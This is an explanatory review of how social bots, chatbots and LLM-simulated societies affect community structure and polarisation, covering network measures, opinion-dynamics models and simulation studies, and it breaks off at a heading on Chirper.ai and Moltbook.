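# How AI agents in social networks change human communities, and whether they polarise or fragment them

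## Communities in a network and the ways an AI agent can alter them

An online social network consists of accounts and the links between them, and software now runs many of the accounts. Some programs post, reply and follow other accounts, while others help people write messages or act as private companions. The term AI agent covers all of these, from a script that reposts a hashtag to a language model that can hold a conversation. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) note in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* that researchers have mostly studied how such accounts produce and amplify content, and know far less about how they affect relationships between people. Agents might connect separate groups, reinforce existing ones, or weaken the ties inside them.

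### Ties, communities and bridges

A tie is a link between two accounts or people, such as a follow, a retweet, a friendship or membership of the same discussion group. A community is a set of people with more ties among themselves than to the rest of the network. This definition is loose, and Fortunato and Newman (2022), in *20 years of network community detection*, call the task of finding communities "not very well posed". Many methods put each person in exactly one group, but others allow overlap, which suits social life better because a person can belong to a workplace, a church and a football club.

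Communities form partly through homophily, the tendency of similar people to form and keep ties. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of evidence for it. In one national survey of Americans, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants said they discussed important matters with anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that random choice would produce. This is partly because people prefer similar contacts and partly because they can only befriend those they meet. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) describes a cycle in which people choose similar contacts, these choices produce groups of similar people, and those groups supply the next contacts. An agent could alter this cycle by changing whom people want to know or whom they meet.

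A bridging tie joins members of different communities. The sociologist Granovetter (1973) argued that ties between acquaintances, though weak, are important because close friends tend to know one another already, while an acquaintance is often the only link between two close-knit circles. People with few bridging ties hear little from distant parts of the network. Bridging ties tend to be fragile because ties between dissimilar people dissolve at a higher rate, as McPherson and colleagues report. Network researchers call the making and breaking of ties over time rewiring.

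### Polarisation, sorting and fragmentation

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena called "polarisation". Research on AI agents mostly concerns four outcomes, only two of which are usually given that name.

Opinion polarisation means that opinions spread out or gather at opposite ends. Affective polarisation means dislike of people on the other political side. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper on the United States traces how scholars shifted their focus from disagreement over policy to emotion between partisans. Some studies suggest that dislike can grow while policy differences stay the same. Sorting means that people rearrange their ties so that groups become more uniform, even if nobody changes an opinion. MediaWell's *Vicious, Hateful, and Divisive Partisans*, a research review from the Social Science Research Council, applies the related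 term "social sorting" to American parties and neighbourhoods that have grown more uniform. Fragmentation means that a network loses ties until groups thin out or break apart, whatever their members believe.

Opinion polarisation, affective polarisation, sorting and fragmentation can each happen without the others. For example, eight people might form two discussion groups of four, where each group has two supporters and two opponents of some policy and everyone has a tie to everyone else in their group. If both camps adopt more extreme versions of their views and nobody changes groups, opinions have polarised but the network has not changed. If they keep their views and groups but come to despise the other camp, only affective polarisation has occurred. If the two opponents in the first group trade places with the two supporters in the second, only sorting has occurred. Each group is now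 unanimous, although nobody has changed their opinion and the number of ties is the same. If half the ties inside each group lapse while opinions stay the same, the groups have begun to fragment.

People can sort themselves into different groups without changing their opinions. In a chat study reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), participants revised their stance in only 6.4% of cases, so the make-up of groups changed mainly because people moved between them.

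### Measuring a community

The simplest measure is density, the number of ties present divided by the number possible. Four people can have six ties, so a group of four with three ties has a density of 0.5.

A person's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of their contacts who are tied to each other. If someone has k contacts with e ties among them, the coefficient is 2e / (k(k − 1)). For example, four contacts make six pairs, so if three of those pairs know each other, the coefficient is 0.5. When the coefficient is high, a person who loses one friendship is still connected to that former friend through mutual friends.

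Assortativity measures how far ties join people with similar opinions. For labels such as "supporter" and "opponent", Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* defines it as the share of ties that join people with the same label, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could reach. Random mixing gives 0 and perfect matching gives 1. For opinions on a scale, assortativity is the ordinary correlation between the opinions at the two ends of each tie, which runs from −1 to 1. In the example of the traded places, a third of the ties join people who agree before the trade, compared with half expected by chance, so assortativity is −0.33. It rises to 1 after the trade.

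Modularity uses the same subtraction with communities in place of opinions. It is a score for how far ties fall inside communities beyond what chance would give. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, counts the ties inside groups, subtracts the count that chance alone would be likely to produce there, and rescales the result. The subtraction is there for a reason that *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* makes plain: anyone who put the whole network into a single community would find 100% of ties inside it and learn nothing. The version in Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, amounts to this:

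Q = sum over communities of [ (ties inside / all ties) − (sum of members' ties / twice all ties)² ]

Q is 0.5 before and after the members trade places, because the trade changes who is in each group but not the pattern of ties. Modularity calculated on the groups therefore does not detect sorting by opinion.

Modularity (Q) has a second limitation, which matters more for AI agents. Suppose two groups of four people each have all six possible internal ties, and two bridging ties join the groups, making 14 ties in all. If each tie is counted once for every group member it joins, each group has a total of 14, with 12 from its internal ties and two from the bridging ties. Each group then contributes 6/14 − (14/28)², or 0.179, so Q is 0.36.

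Suppose an agent introduces strangers from different groups and two more bridging ties form. There are now 16 ties, each group contributes 6/16 − (16/32)² = 0.125, and Q falls to 0.25. If instead three ties lapse inside each group in the original network, eight ties remain, each group contributes 3/8 − (8/16)² = 0.125, and Q also falls to 0.25.

| Network | Inside ties | Bridging ties | Modularity | Assortativity | Density inside groups | Mean clustering |
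|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Two bridging ties added | 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Three ties lost in each group | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

The values in the assortativity column apply when everyone in one group supports a policy and everyone in the other opposes it. The values in the clustering column apply when the bridging ties join separate pairs of people and the surviving ties in the thinned groups form a chain.

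The fall from 0.36 to 0.25 alone could mean either that two groups have formed ties with each other or that they have lost ties among their own members. Assortativity cannot distinguish these cases because it falls by the same amount in both. Mean clustering does differ between them, but it also drops when people merely gain outside contacts, because a new acquaintance usually does not know one's old friends. Density inside the original groups distinguishes the cases most clearly here, since it stays at 1.0 when bridges form and halves when ties lapse. Using it properly requires following the same members over time. Li and colleagues do this by measuring density within fixed communities, and they also measure clustering around individuals.

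The eight-person case is an example of a more general result. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that a network of separate groups, each connected by as few ties as possible, can have exactly the same modularity as a network of separate groups in which everyone knows everyone. Yet *Party Polarization in Congress* (2009), a study of roll-call votes, treats modularity as exactly what people mean when they call groups polarised. Treating the two as the same may do less harm in a legislature, where members keep voting, than on a platform where people can fall silent or leave.

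Raw scores also mislead because they can be high even on random networks. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight structural measures of polarisation, including modularity, and found this problem in all of them. One measure estimates how likely a walker who follows ties at random is to stay on one side. A Twitter conversation about a British leaders' debate in 2015 scored 0.57 on it, and still scored 0.27 after the researchers shuffled the ties while keeping each account's number of ties. For a hashtag from the 2019 Finnish election, the real network scored 0.68 and the shuffled versions averaged 0.74. The researchers attributed this to hubs, accounts with so many ties that the walker gets trapped near them. A prolific bot is such a hub, so it could raise a score without dividing anybody. In a test on 203 networks, comparing each network with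 its own shuffled versions improved the measures' ability to identify polarised networks by 38% to 220%.

An algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity can also merge small communities that are clearly separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 groups of five, each fully tied inside and linked in a ring by single ties. Treating each group as its own community gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs gives 0.888, so the algorithm would prefer the merged division. In general, the method can miss groups with fewer internal ties than the square root of half the ties in the whole network. The protest network that Li and colleagues examined had 372,932 ties, which puts the limit at about 430 internal ties, far more than a close-knit circle of activists would have. Li and colleagues used a different method, which builds communities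 from overlapping sets of four accounts that all have ties to one another.

### Taking the agents out first

All of these measures give wrong results if the question concerns people and agents stay in the data. For example, two groups of four people might have no ties between them, while a bot follows and exchanges replies with all eight. In the full network, everyone is within two steps of everyone else. Removing every automated account and its ties leaves the human-only network, which in this case is two separate groups with no path between them.

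Agents can also hide the loosening of a community. If the ties remaining in a group of four people form a chain, no one's friends know each other and clustering is zero. Adding one bot with a tie to all four raises the people's mean clustering coefficient to 0.83, but every triangle includes the bot.

Removing agents also has limits. A bot that carries news between two groups informs people on both sides, but the human-only network omits this link. It also doesn't show how people would have connected if the agents had never existed, because it still includes friendships the agents prompted and lacks those they spoiled. Estimating this requires a comparison with an earlier period or with similar people who met fewer agents.

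Researchers must also know which accounts to delete. Li and colleagues counted an account as a bot when it scored above 0.65 on Botometer, a public detection tool, and their own classifier agreed. They set aside scores between 0.5 and 0.65 as unknown, then repeated the analysis with stricter cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.75. They worried more about mistaking people for bots than about missing bots, because the first error makes exposure to automation look greater than it is. Deleting a person mistaken for a bot also removes real friendships from the network.

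### Kinds of agent and routes of influence

The most familiar agent is the social bot, an automated or partly automated account on a social platform that may or may not disclose that it is a bot. A chatbot can also join a group discussion as a participant or a helper. A writing assistant has no account of its own, but suggests words that a person sends under their own name. An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, usually in a private conversation that doesn't appear in maps of the public network. Deleting accounts can therefore remove social bots and group chatbots, but not writing assistants or companions. Researchers have to look for the effects of those two in what people write and whom they still see.

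A recommender ranks posts or suggests accounts to follow. Unlike a bot, it shapes the network without being a member of it, and users cannot follow it or argue with it. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) classes recommenders as background infrastructure. Recommenders and bots still interact, because a recommender helps determine how many people see what a bot posts.

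AI agents can change the ties between people in five ways. The most studied is posting or repeating content that shifts opinions or gives people new reasons to follow or unfollow one another. An agent can also change ties directly, by suggesting that two strangers connect or that someone cut off a contact who behaves badly. Third, an agent can change the tone of a conversation. A writing assistant may keep two opponents talking by softening their messages, or drive them into separate conversations by making the messages harsher.

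People may also react to the agent itself. Those who suspect that an account is automated may trust their neighbours less, leave, or unite against it, even if they ignore everything it posts. Finally, people may spend time with an AI companion or attention on answering bots that they might otherwise have given to friends, and ties that nobody maintains tend to lapse.

An AI agent can alter a network in several ways at once, and the effects may oppose each other. For example, an AI companion might take up evenings its user would have spent with friends, but also coach the user to call their brother after a quarrel. So even an accurate measurement of a change in the network does not show what caused it.

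### What each kind of study can show

The choice of method has already led to conflicting findings on a related question, whether social media users mostly hear their own side. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies of it. Studies based on homophily and computational analysis of platform data often found that users do mostly hear their own side, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tended to find otherwise. Both findings can be right, since someone may retweet only allies and still hear other views on the evening news.

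Researchers use mathematical models to work out what follows from stated rules. They can give simulated people one rule for changing opinions and another for changing their connections, add a few bots, and run the system thousands of times with everything else held fixed. The results can show that a mechanism could work and under which conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Simulated societies of language models replace the hand-written rules with generated conversation. Their behaviour is richer and harder to explain, and it is evidence about people only as far as the models resemble people.

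Laboratory experiments put real people into small networks and assign the agents at random, so the cause of a difference between conditions is clear. The experiments are usually short, and strangers recruited for an hour have little to lose by leaving a group. The number of participants can also make an experiment seem larger than it is. Huq and colleagues had 557 participants, but everyone in a session influences everyone else, so the sample size for studying group structure is 60, the number of sessions.

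In field experiments, researchers release agents on a working platform or change some users' feeds, then observe real accounts. This adds realism but reduces control, since treated users talk to untreated ones, which blurs the comparison. Changing the feeds of a small share of users also cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

Observational studies can cover millions of accounts, as well as events that no experimenter could stage. Their weakness is that bots are not spread across communities at random. If bots concentrate in communities that are already in a bitter dispute, those communities may lose ties because of the dispute rather than the bots. Adjusting for earlier density and activity removes only the differences that the researchers measured. Retweets are also an imperfect measure of ties, since two people who stop retweeting each other may still be friends.

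Research on companion chatbots faces the same selection problem. If heavy users in a survey are lonelier than others, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. Trials that assign people to use a chatbot for some weeks can separate the two explanations if participants keep to their assignment. In most such studies, researchers ask only one person how connected they feel. To learn whether a friendship has weakened, they would also need to ask the friend.

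## Mathematical models of bots among people

In a mathematical model of opinion spread, the modeller decides which opinions the members of an artificial society can hold, who has ties to whom, and how an opinion changes after contact with another member. A bot is usually represented as a member that sends messages but never changes its own opinion. Whether it unites or divides people depends largely on how they respond to views unlike their own.

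### Bots that pull on an average

The simplest rule is averaging. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. If chains of ties connect everybody, opinions converge on a single value. A stubborn agent is a member that never updates its opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that with one such agent, the group still reaches consensus, on the agent's opinion. Giving the agent less weight only slows this down.

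Two stubborn agents that disagree make consensus impossible. In a three-member example from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), a person between two stubborn agents ends up halfway between them. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, study a version in which people meet at random. After each meeting, a person moves part of the way towards the other's opinion:

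new opinion = (1 − θ) × own opinion + θ × other's opinion

Here θ is the trust placed in the other person, greater than 0 and at most 1. When stubborn agents disagree, an ordinary member's opinion never stops fluctuating around a long-run average. That average is a weighted average of their contacts' long-run averages, so it is possible to calculate the average opinions that rival bots would produce in two communities.

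Bots can be added to the earlier example of two fully tied groups of four people joined by two bridging ties. Opposition to a policy scores 0, support scores 1, and everyone weighs their contacts equally. If an opposing bot has ties to everyone in the first group and a supporting bot has ties to everyone in the second, the groups' long-run opinions average 0.23 and 0.77. If both bots have ties to all eight people, everyone averages 0.5. The bots are identical in both cases, so the gap between the groups comes entirely from giving each bot its own audience.

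Differences in opinion between communities are harder to maintain in large networks. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when opinions mix quickly and few ties lead to stubborn agents, each of those agents influences most people about equally. Lasting differences therefore require slow mixing or a large share of ties to the bots.

Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, simulated 800 people and 200 bots on an opinion scale from −1 to 1, with every bot fixed at 1. On average, a person listened to about 24 people and six bots. The whole distribution of opinion moved towards the bots. The researchers argue that the effects of equal numbers of bots at both extremes would balance, because bots in this model cannot choose their audience. Without any bots, the model produced two camps, averaging −0.37 and 0.37, when people followed media that matched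 their own leanings. One-sided bots then shifted this already divided population.

*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) models people who voice one of two opinions and remember only some past messages. In this model, a single bot makes everyone more likely to voice an opinion only if the bot's bias towards it exceeds the level at which the network would otherwise settle. For example, if people would voice the opinion 60% of the time without the bot, a bot with a bias of 0.7 raises that figure, but a bot with a bias of 0.5 does not. How people are connected affects the size of the shift but not its direction.

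### How a strong bot can cut off its own followers

In averaging models, people never stop listening to those who disagree with them. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, drop this assumption. They wanted to explain why bots seem to have contact with few people while their messages travel far. They build on a model by the political scientist Axelrod, in which people copy beliefs from one another, more readily from those who already resemble them.

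Each person holds three beliefs, and each belief comes in three versions. At every step, one member sends a neighbour a belief on which the two differ. The neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they already hold in common:

chance of adoption = beliefs in common / 3

Keijzer and Mäs add one bot whose three beliefs never change. One is foreign, meaning that nobody else holds it at the start, so anyone who holds it later got it from the bot, directly or through others. The other two are ordinary, and without them the bot would have nothing in common with anyone. Each ordinary belief has a one-in-three chance of matching a given person's, so about 44% of people start with no belief in common with the bot and cannot learn from it directly.

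Suppose the bot holds beliefs F, 1 and 1, where F is the foreign belief. Ann has a tie to the bot and holds 2, 1 and 3. Her friend Ben has no tie to the bot and holds 2, 2 and 3.

| Stage | Ann's beliefs | In common with the bot | In common with Ben | Chance that Ben adopts a belief from Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Ann has adopted the foreign belief | F, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
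| Ann has adopted all the bot's beliefs | F, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle stage Ann can still influence Ben. If he copies her second belief, they again have two in common, and the chance that he will accept F from her rises to 2/3. But if Ann first adopts the bot's third belief as well, she and Ben have nothing in common, and no belief can pass between them even though their tie still exists.

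A strong bot can do this to many of its contacts at once. They come to agree with the bot and with one another, while the people around them settle on other beliefs. The simulation stops when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. By then the population either shares a single set of beliefs or has split into closed segments, which Axelrod called polarisation. The ties stay fixed, so density, clustering and modularity do not change, but assortativity rises because most neighbours now agree. The model therefore produces opinion polarisation without sorting or fragmentation.

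Keijzer and Mäs placed 144 people on a ring and linked each one to the 12 nearest neighbours. They varied the bot's connectedness (the share of people linked to it) and its activity (the probability that the next message comes from the bot), each from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times.

On average, bots that had more ties and sent more messages spread the foreign belief to fewer people. At an activity level of 0.15, raising connectedness from its lowest to its highest value increased adoption from 5% to 73% among direct contacts but reduced it from 79% to 4% among everyone else.

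The drop from 79% to 4% mostly reflects people moving from one category to the other. The percentages make sense only as shares of the whole population. A bot with a connectedness of 0.05 has ties to about 5% of people, so a figure of 5% means it persuaded nearly all of them. Keijzer and Mäs also state that the share of direct contacts who are persuaded falls as connectedness rises, which would be false if the figures were shares of direct contacts. Adding the two categories gives total adoption of about 84% for the least connected bot and 77% for the most connected, a fall of seven percentage points. Their regression on all runs implies a similar fall, from 89% to 79%.

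Activity has a larger effect when the bot has many ties. At a connectedness of 0.95, raising activity reduced adoption among direct contacts from 84% to 55% of the population. According to the regression, total adoption is about 94% when connectedness and activity are both at their lowest. When both are at their highest, it is 56%, and the rest of the population ends up out of the bot's reach.

The most extreme activity levels are the least realistic. A bot with an activity of 0.95 sends 19 of every 20 messages in the network. Even at 0.15, it sends about 25 times as many as an ordinary member. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research in which bots started about 21% of interactions on Twitter, but those interactions were spread across many bot accounts. At the most realistic activity levels, the advantage of weak bots is probably modest.

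The pattern held when Keijzer and Mäs had members write to all their contacts at once, when random rewiring reduced clustering, when people sat on a grid, and when some ties ran in only one direction. It reversed when the bot had ties only to the twelfth of people with the fewest contacts. In that case, a more active bot persuaded more of the population. This bot even did slightly better than one with ties to the twelfth with the most contacts, perhaps because small, tight circles reinforce a new belief.

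*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) also found that bots do more damage by targeting random users than by targeting hubs. In that model, posts compete for users' limited attention, and the damage depends mostly on whether bots penetrate a critical fraction of the network. Wide reach therefore helps bots that compete for attention, but it can make a bot less effective if its followers lose touch with their friends.

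### Bots that make one side fall silent

A bot can also change what people say without changing what they think. In the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their side look even smaller. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) modelled this process with bots in *Are social bots a real threat?* The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a network of 1,000 virtual participants whose opinions were evenly split.

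Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, set out the rule in full. Each person has a fixed opinion and looks only at contacts who are speaking:

opinion climate = (contacts who agree − contacts who disagree) / all contacts who are speaking

The model adds this number to the person's confidence at every step. People speak as long as their confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeds their tendency to self-censor. Someone with three contacts speaking on their side and two against has a climate of 1/5, so their confidence grows. If two bots join the opposing side, the climate becomes −1/7 and their confidence shrinks. Once that person falls silent, friends on the same side see one fewer ally, and some of them may fall silent too.

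Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases. The result depended on the bots' position and the network's density. If "two out of three" means that the bots' side won two-thirds of the time, the gain is smaller than it sounds, because either side of an evenly split population would win about half the time by chance.

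Cabrera and colleagues ran the same rule without bots on networks of 1,000 people in ten communities. They held the overall density of ties constant, so more ties between communities meant fewer inside them. With no ties between communities, 20% of the minority side was still speaking at the end, because that side was the majority in some communities. As ties between communities increased, the figure fell to about 1.5%. About 2.5% of the minority kept speaking when there were two communities, compared with up to 10% when there were ten.

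Under these rules, an agent that introduced people across communities could help silence a minority. Measuring polarisation from posts would then show growing agreement, although nobody had changed their mind. The finding applies to communities that each begin with a roughly even mix of opinions, and requires the smaller side to make up at least about 30% of the population. Cabrera and colleagues did not model communities that already lean different ways.

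### Language models that follow the crowd sooner

The bots in these models influence others but are immune to influence themselves. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, study the opposite case, in which artificial agents respond to their neighbours more readily than people do. The key quantity is the adoption threshold, the share of a person's contacts who must adopt something before that person will:

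threshold = (appeal of the status quo − appeal of the new option) / weight given to others' choices

If the status quo is ahead by 1 and the weight is 2, the threshold is 0.5, so half of a person's contacts must switch before that person does. If the weight is 4, a quarter is enough.

Feng and colleagues estimated thresholds from two experiments in which people had chosen between energy policies or between messaging apps. They then had five language models make the same kinds of choices, with each model answering as a particular participant described by traits such as age, education and income. In the policy experiment, the share of peers in favour accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, 51% in GPT-3.5's and 12% in GPT-5 mini's. But all five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments.

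The researchers next simulated adoption on 18 real friendship networks from American schools, with between 25 and 1,877 students. They gave some positions thresholds estimated from people and the rest thresholds estimated from language models. When GPT-3.5 agents filled 20% of the positions and a random 1% of members adopted first, support for energy policies was 1.14 times as high as in an all-human network, and the number switching to a new messaging app was 2.22 times as high.

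These totals include the agents themselves, so they do not show how many more people adopted. If the agents supported the policies at 1.7 times the human rate, total support would reach 1.14 times its former level even if no more people supported them. None of the five models is a leading one today, and newer models may respond differently to what others choose.

An agent with a low threshold can still change human behaviour if it has a bridging tie. In the two groups of four, suppose everyone in the first group has adopted an app, nobody in the second has, and everyone's threshold is 0.5. Each of the two people in the second group with a bridging tie has four contacts, only one of whom has adopted the app, so nobody in the second group adopts it. If an agent with a threshold of 0.25 replaces one of these two people, the agent adopts. Half the contacts of the other person with a bridging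 tie have then adopted, so that person does too. The remaining two members now have two adopters among their three contacts and also adopt, so the agent has made the two communities more alike without adding a tie.

### Which assumptions divide people, and how far data support them

Bots that draw everyone towards one view under one rule can divide people under another.

| Model | Conditions that favour agreement | Conditions that favour division | Comparison with human data |
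|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with stubborn agents (Abrahamsson and colleagues; Acemoglu and colleagues) | A single stubborn agent | Stubborn agents that disagree, especially with separate audiences | Mathematical proofs |
| Averaging with media (Fraiman and colleagues) | People trust contacts more than media, or all media carry the same message | People follow media that match their leanings | Mathematical proofs, illustrated by simulations |
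| Copying from similar people (Keijzer and Mäs) | A bot with few ties and few messages | A bot with many ties and many messages | No direct test |
| Spiral of silence (Cabrera and colleagues) | Many ties between communities, though the agreement is only in public | Many communities with few ties between them | Rules based on earlier research; results unchecked |
| Adoption thresholds (Feng and colleagues) | Agents with low thresholds | Rival behaviours, which the model leaves out | Thresholds estimated from people; spread simulated |

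In these models, lasting divisions form when people receive different messages or stop being influenced by those unlike them. Keijzer and Mäs note that earlier work found the same advantage for weak influence in a different family of models, where people average opinions but ignore any that are too far from their own, so the result is not limited to Axelrod's rule. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence than a test on people, and Keijzer and Mäs call their effect "still a largely untested hypothesis".

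Feng and colleagues have the firmest evidence about individuals because they estimated thresholds from people's own choices, but they did not observe anything spreading through a mixed network. In *Carthago Delenda Est*, Low, Fung and colleagues (2024) checked a model at the platform level. They set its parameters from social media data and then reproduced patterns in a second dataset. The match makes the model more credible, but it does not establish why people changed their opinions, because different rules can produce similar patterns.

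Another weakness of these models is that they treat most bots as stubborn people. Keijzer and Mäs expect the effect they found to hold for human users as well. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that people may treat a machine differently from a person, and recommend models in which humans and bots differ in their ability to learn and their access to information.

Language models make this distinction more important, because a chatbot can present itself differently to each person. Under Axelrod's rule, a bot that matched someone's other two beliefs and promoted only the foreign one would have a 2/3 chance of success at each attempt. The person would keep their other beliefs, and so would still have much in common with their friends. Such a bot could persuade more people than the fixed bot while dividing them less.

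The models of Keijzer and Mäs, Cabrera and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all keep ties fixed. Feng and colleagues call it an open question how ties and behaviour evolve together in mixed networks of people and AI. Ties can change in some related models. Low and colleagues describe an earlier model in which people sometimes cut ties with those who hold a minority opinion, and Santos, Lelkes and Levin modelled friend suggestions that create new ties.

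The model keeps Ann's tie to Ben in place even after she has adopted all the bot's beliefs and the tie carries no influence. If she replaced Ben with someone who shared her new beliefs, the split in opinion would also lead to sorting. If she and others dropped such ties without replacing them, their community would begin to fragment.

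## Simulated societies of language models and platforms used only by AI

In rule-based models, a formula determines whether Ann accepts a belief from Ben. Researchers can instead use a language model to make such decisions. They give each simulated user a persona, a short description of the user's age, job, politics and interests. At each step, the program picks a user, gives the language model that user's persona and a feed of recent posts, and asks what the user would do. The answer may be a new post, a repost, or a decision to follow or unfollow someone, and the program updates the network accordingly. No rule makes users prefer their own side, so if they separate by party, the cause must lie in the language model, the personas or the design of the platform.

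### Six changes to a simulated platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 users, whose personas came from a survey of American voters. The language model GPT-4o-mini made the users' decisions over 10,000 steps. Users could post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each feed held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

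To measure separation by party, the researchers used the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties between groups − ties within groups) / all ties

The index is −1 when every tie stays within a group. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of follows were within a group. The personas never changed, so users sorted into groups without changing their opinions. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates, but the correlation between partisanship and follower count was only 0.11, and in one run it was 0.01.

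The researchers then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real company would adopt.

| Change | Separation by party | Inequality of attention | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | No reduction | Fell sharply | Grew |
| Play down popular posts | No measurable change | Fell | No measurable change |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
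| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Fell (−0.84 to −0.74) | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg's simulation only partly supports their conclusion that these problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform had a simple recommender, because it filled half of each feed with popular posts by strangers. The version that ordered posts by time is a better test. In that version, users still separated by party, but the most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56.

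Favouring empathetic posts was the only change that clearly reduced separation, and the reduction was modest. The five runs of the unaltered platform ranged from −0.74 to −0.89, so the least separated run matched the average with empathetic posts favoured. Users also formed fewer ties under this change, with the average number of followers falling from 6.9 to 5.9. Combining these figures suggests that a typical user gained about 0.2 followers from outside their group and lost about 1.2 from inside it. An earlier simulation, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, found that a feed of posts liked by political opponents led to more constructive conversation between the two sides. Better conversation across party lines may therefore produce few new ties.

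### Letting opinions and ties change together

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let agents change their opinions as well as their contacts. Each main run had 1,000 agents, each starting with only an opinion on a five-point scale from left to right and a set of ties to other agents. In each round, an agent gave reasons for its opinion, kept its current partner or took a random new one, and tried to persuade that partner. Agents then reconsidered their opinions based on the messages they had received.

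At the start, 40% of agents were neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. Interactions within the same camp more than doubled, to between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total. The agents had polarised and sorted themselves by camp. When the researchers imposed random or fixed ties, one camp came to dominate. The freedom to choose contacts seems to have protected the weaker side, much as separate communities protected minorities in the model by Cabrera and colleagues.

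Some of the movement in opinion came from the language model, GPT-3.5. When two right-leaning agents talked only to each other, they occasionally switched to the left, while left-leaning pairs never moved right. One supposedly neutral agent declared strong support for the Democratic party. The researchers then had agents check their statements against their assigned opinions and rewrite any that conflicted. This made the two camps roughly equal in size, but the agents still polarised, so the leftward drift does not explain the split. The split might come partly from the instruction to persuade other agents, which people online do not always try to do.

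Once the camps had formed, telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by 11.8%, though it is much harder to persuade a person to be open-minded. Neutral messages from influential accounts reduced polarisation by 8.8%. Limiting agents to messages from moderate opponents changed opinions by only about 2%.

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared simulated networks with real ones in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. They took about 1,000 active users from each of three online debates: two on Twitter, about Covid-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and one on Bluesky, about the 2024 American election. After reading a feed and writing a post, a simulated user sometimes dropped one contact and followed someone new, a procedure called paired rewiring. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of five language models and with a conventional model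 based on equations.

The language models matched the real networks better than the conventional model did on most measures. In the vaccine debate, for example, the conventional model's error on modularity was 0.064, while the language models' errors were 0.026 to 0.029. But on Bluesky, the conventional model came closest on assortativity. Predicting individuals was much harder. Among users who really changed their stance, the language models were right in 34–46% of cases, compared with 34–41% for the conventional model and about 33% for random choice.

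The rewiring probability that best matched the real network also varied by debate, from 0.03 per step on Bluesky to 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine. A researcher with no real network to match would not know which value to use.

Changing the language model could reverse the outcome. In a separate test with invented users, ChatGPT produced opposing camps over vaccines, while Gemini's users moved towards agreement. Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when instructed to write opposing ones.

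Gu and colleagues also varied which strangers a user could choose from. In the vaccine debate, the final modularity was 0.745 when users were offered people with similar posts and 0.679 when they were offered people far away in the network. Suggesting friends of friends raised what the researchers call stance polarisation, which is the gap between the shares of posts for and against. That gap would be largest if everyone agreed, so it measures how one-sided a debate is rather than how polarised it is.

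Fragmentation has little chance to appear in these three simulations because their agents, unlike real people, cannot leave. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, users cannot unfollow anyone. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, users replace every contact they drop, and in Piao and colleagues' simulation, agents get a new partner whenever they reject the old one.

Polarisation can also spread from a small number of agents to the rest. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) manipulated 10% of the agents in simulated discussions among 30 to 50 agents. Polarisation rose in 44 of 48 combinations of topic, language model and memory system, mostly because of changes among the other agents. When the researchers hid the manipulated agents' posts from everyone else on two of the eight topics, the gap between opposing camps stayed close to its usual level, although the overall spread of opinion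 on one topic still rose from 0.124 to 0.155.

### Chirper.ai and Moltbook

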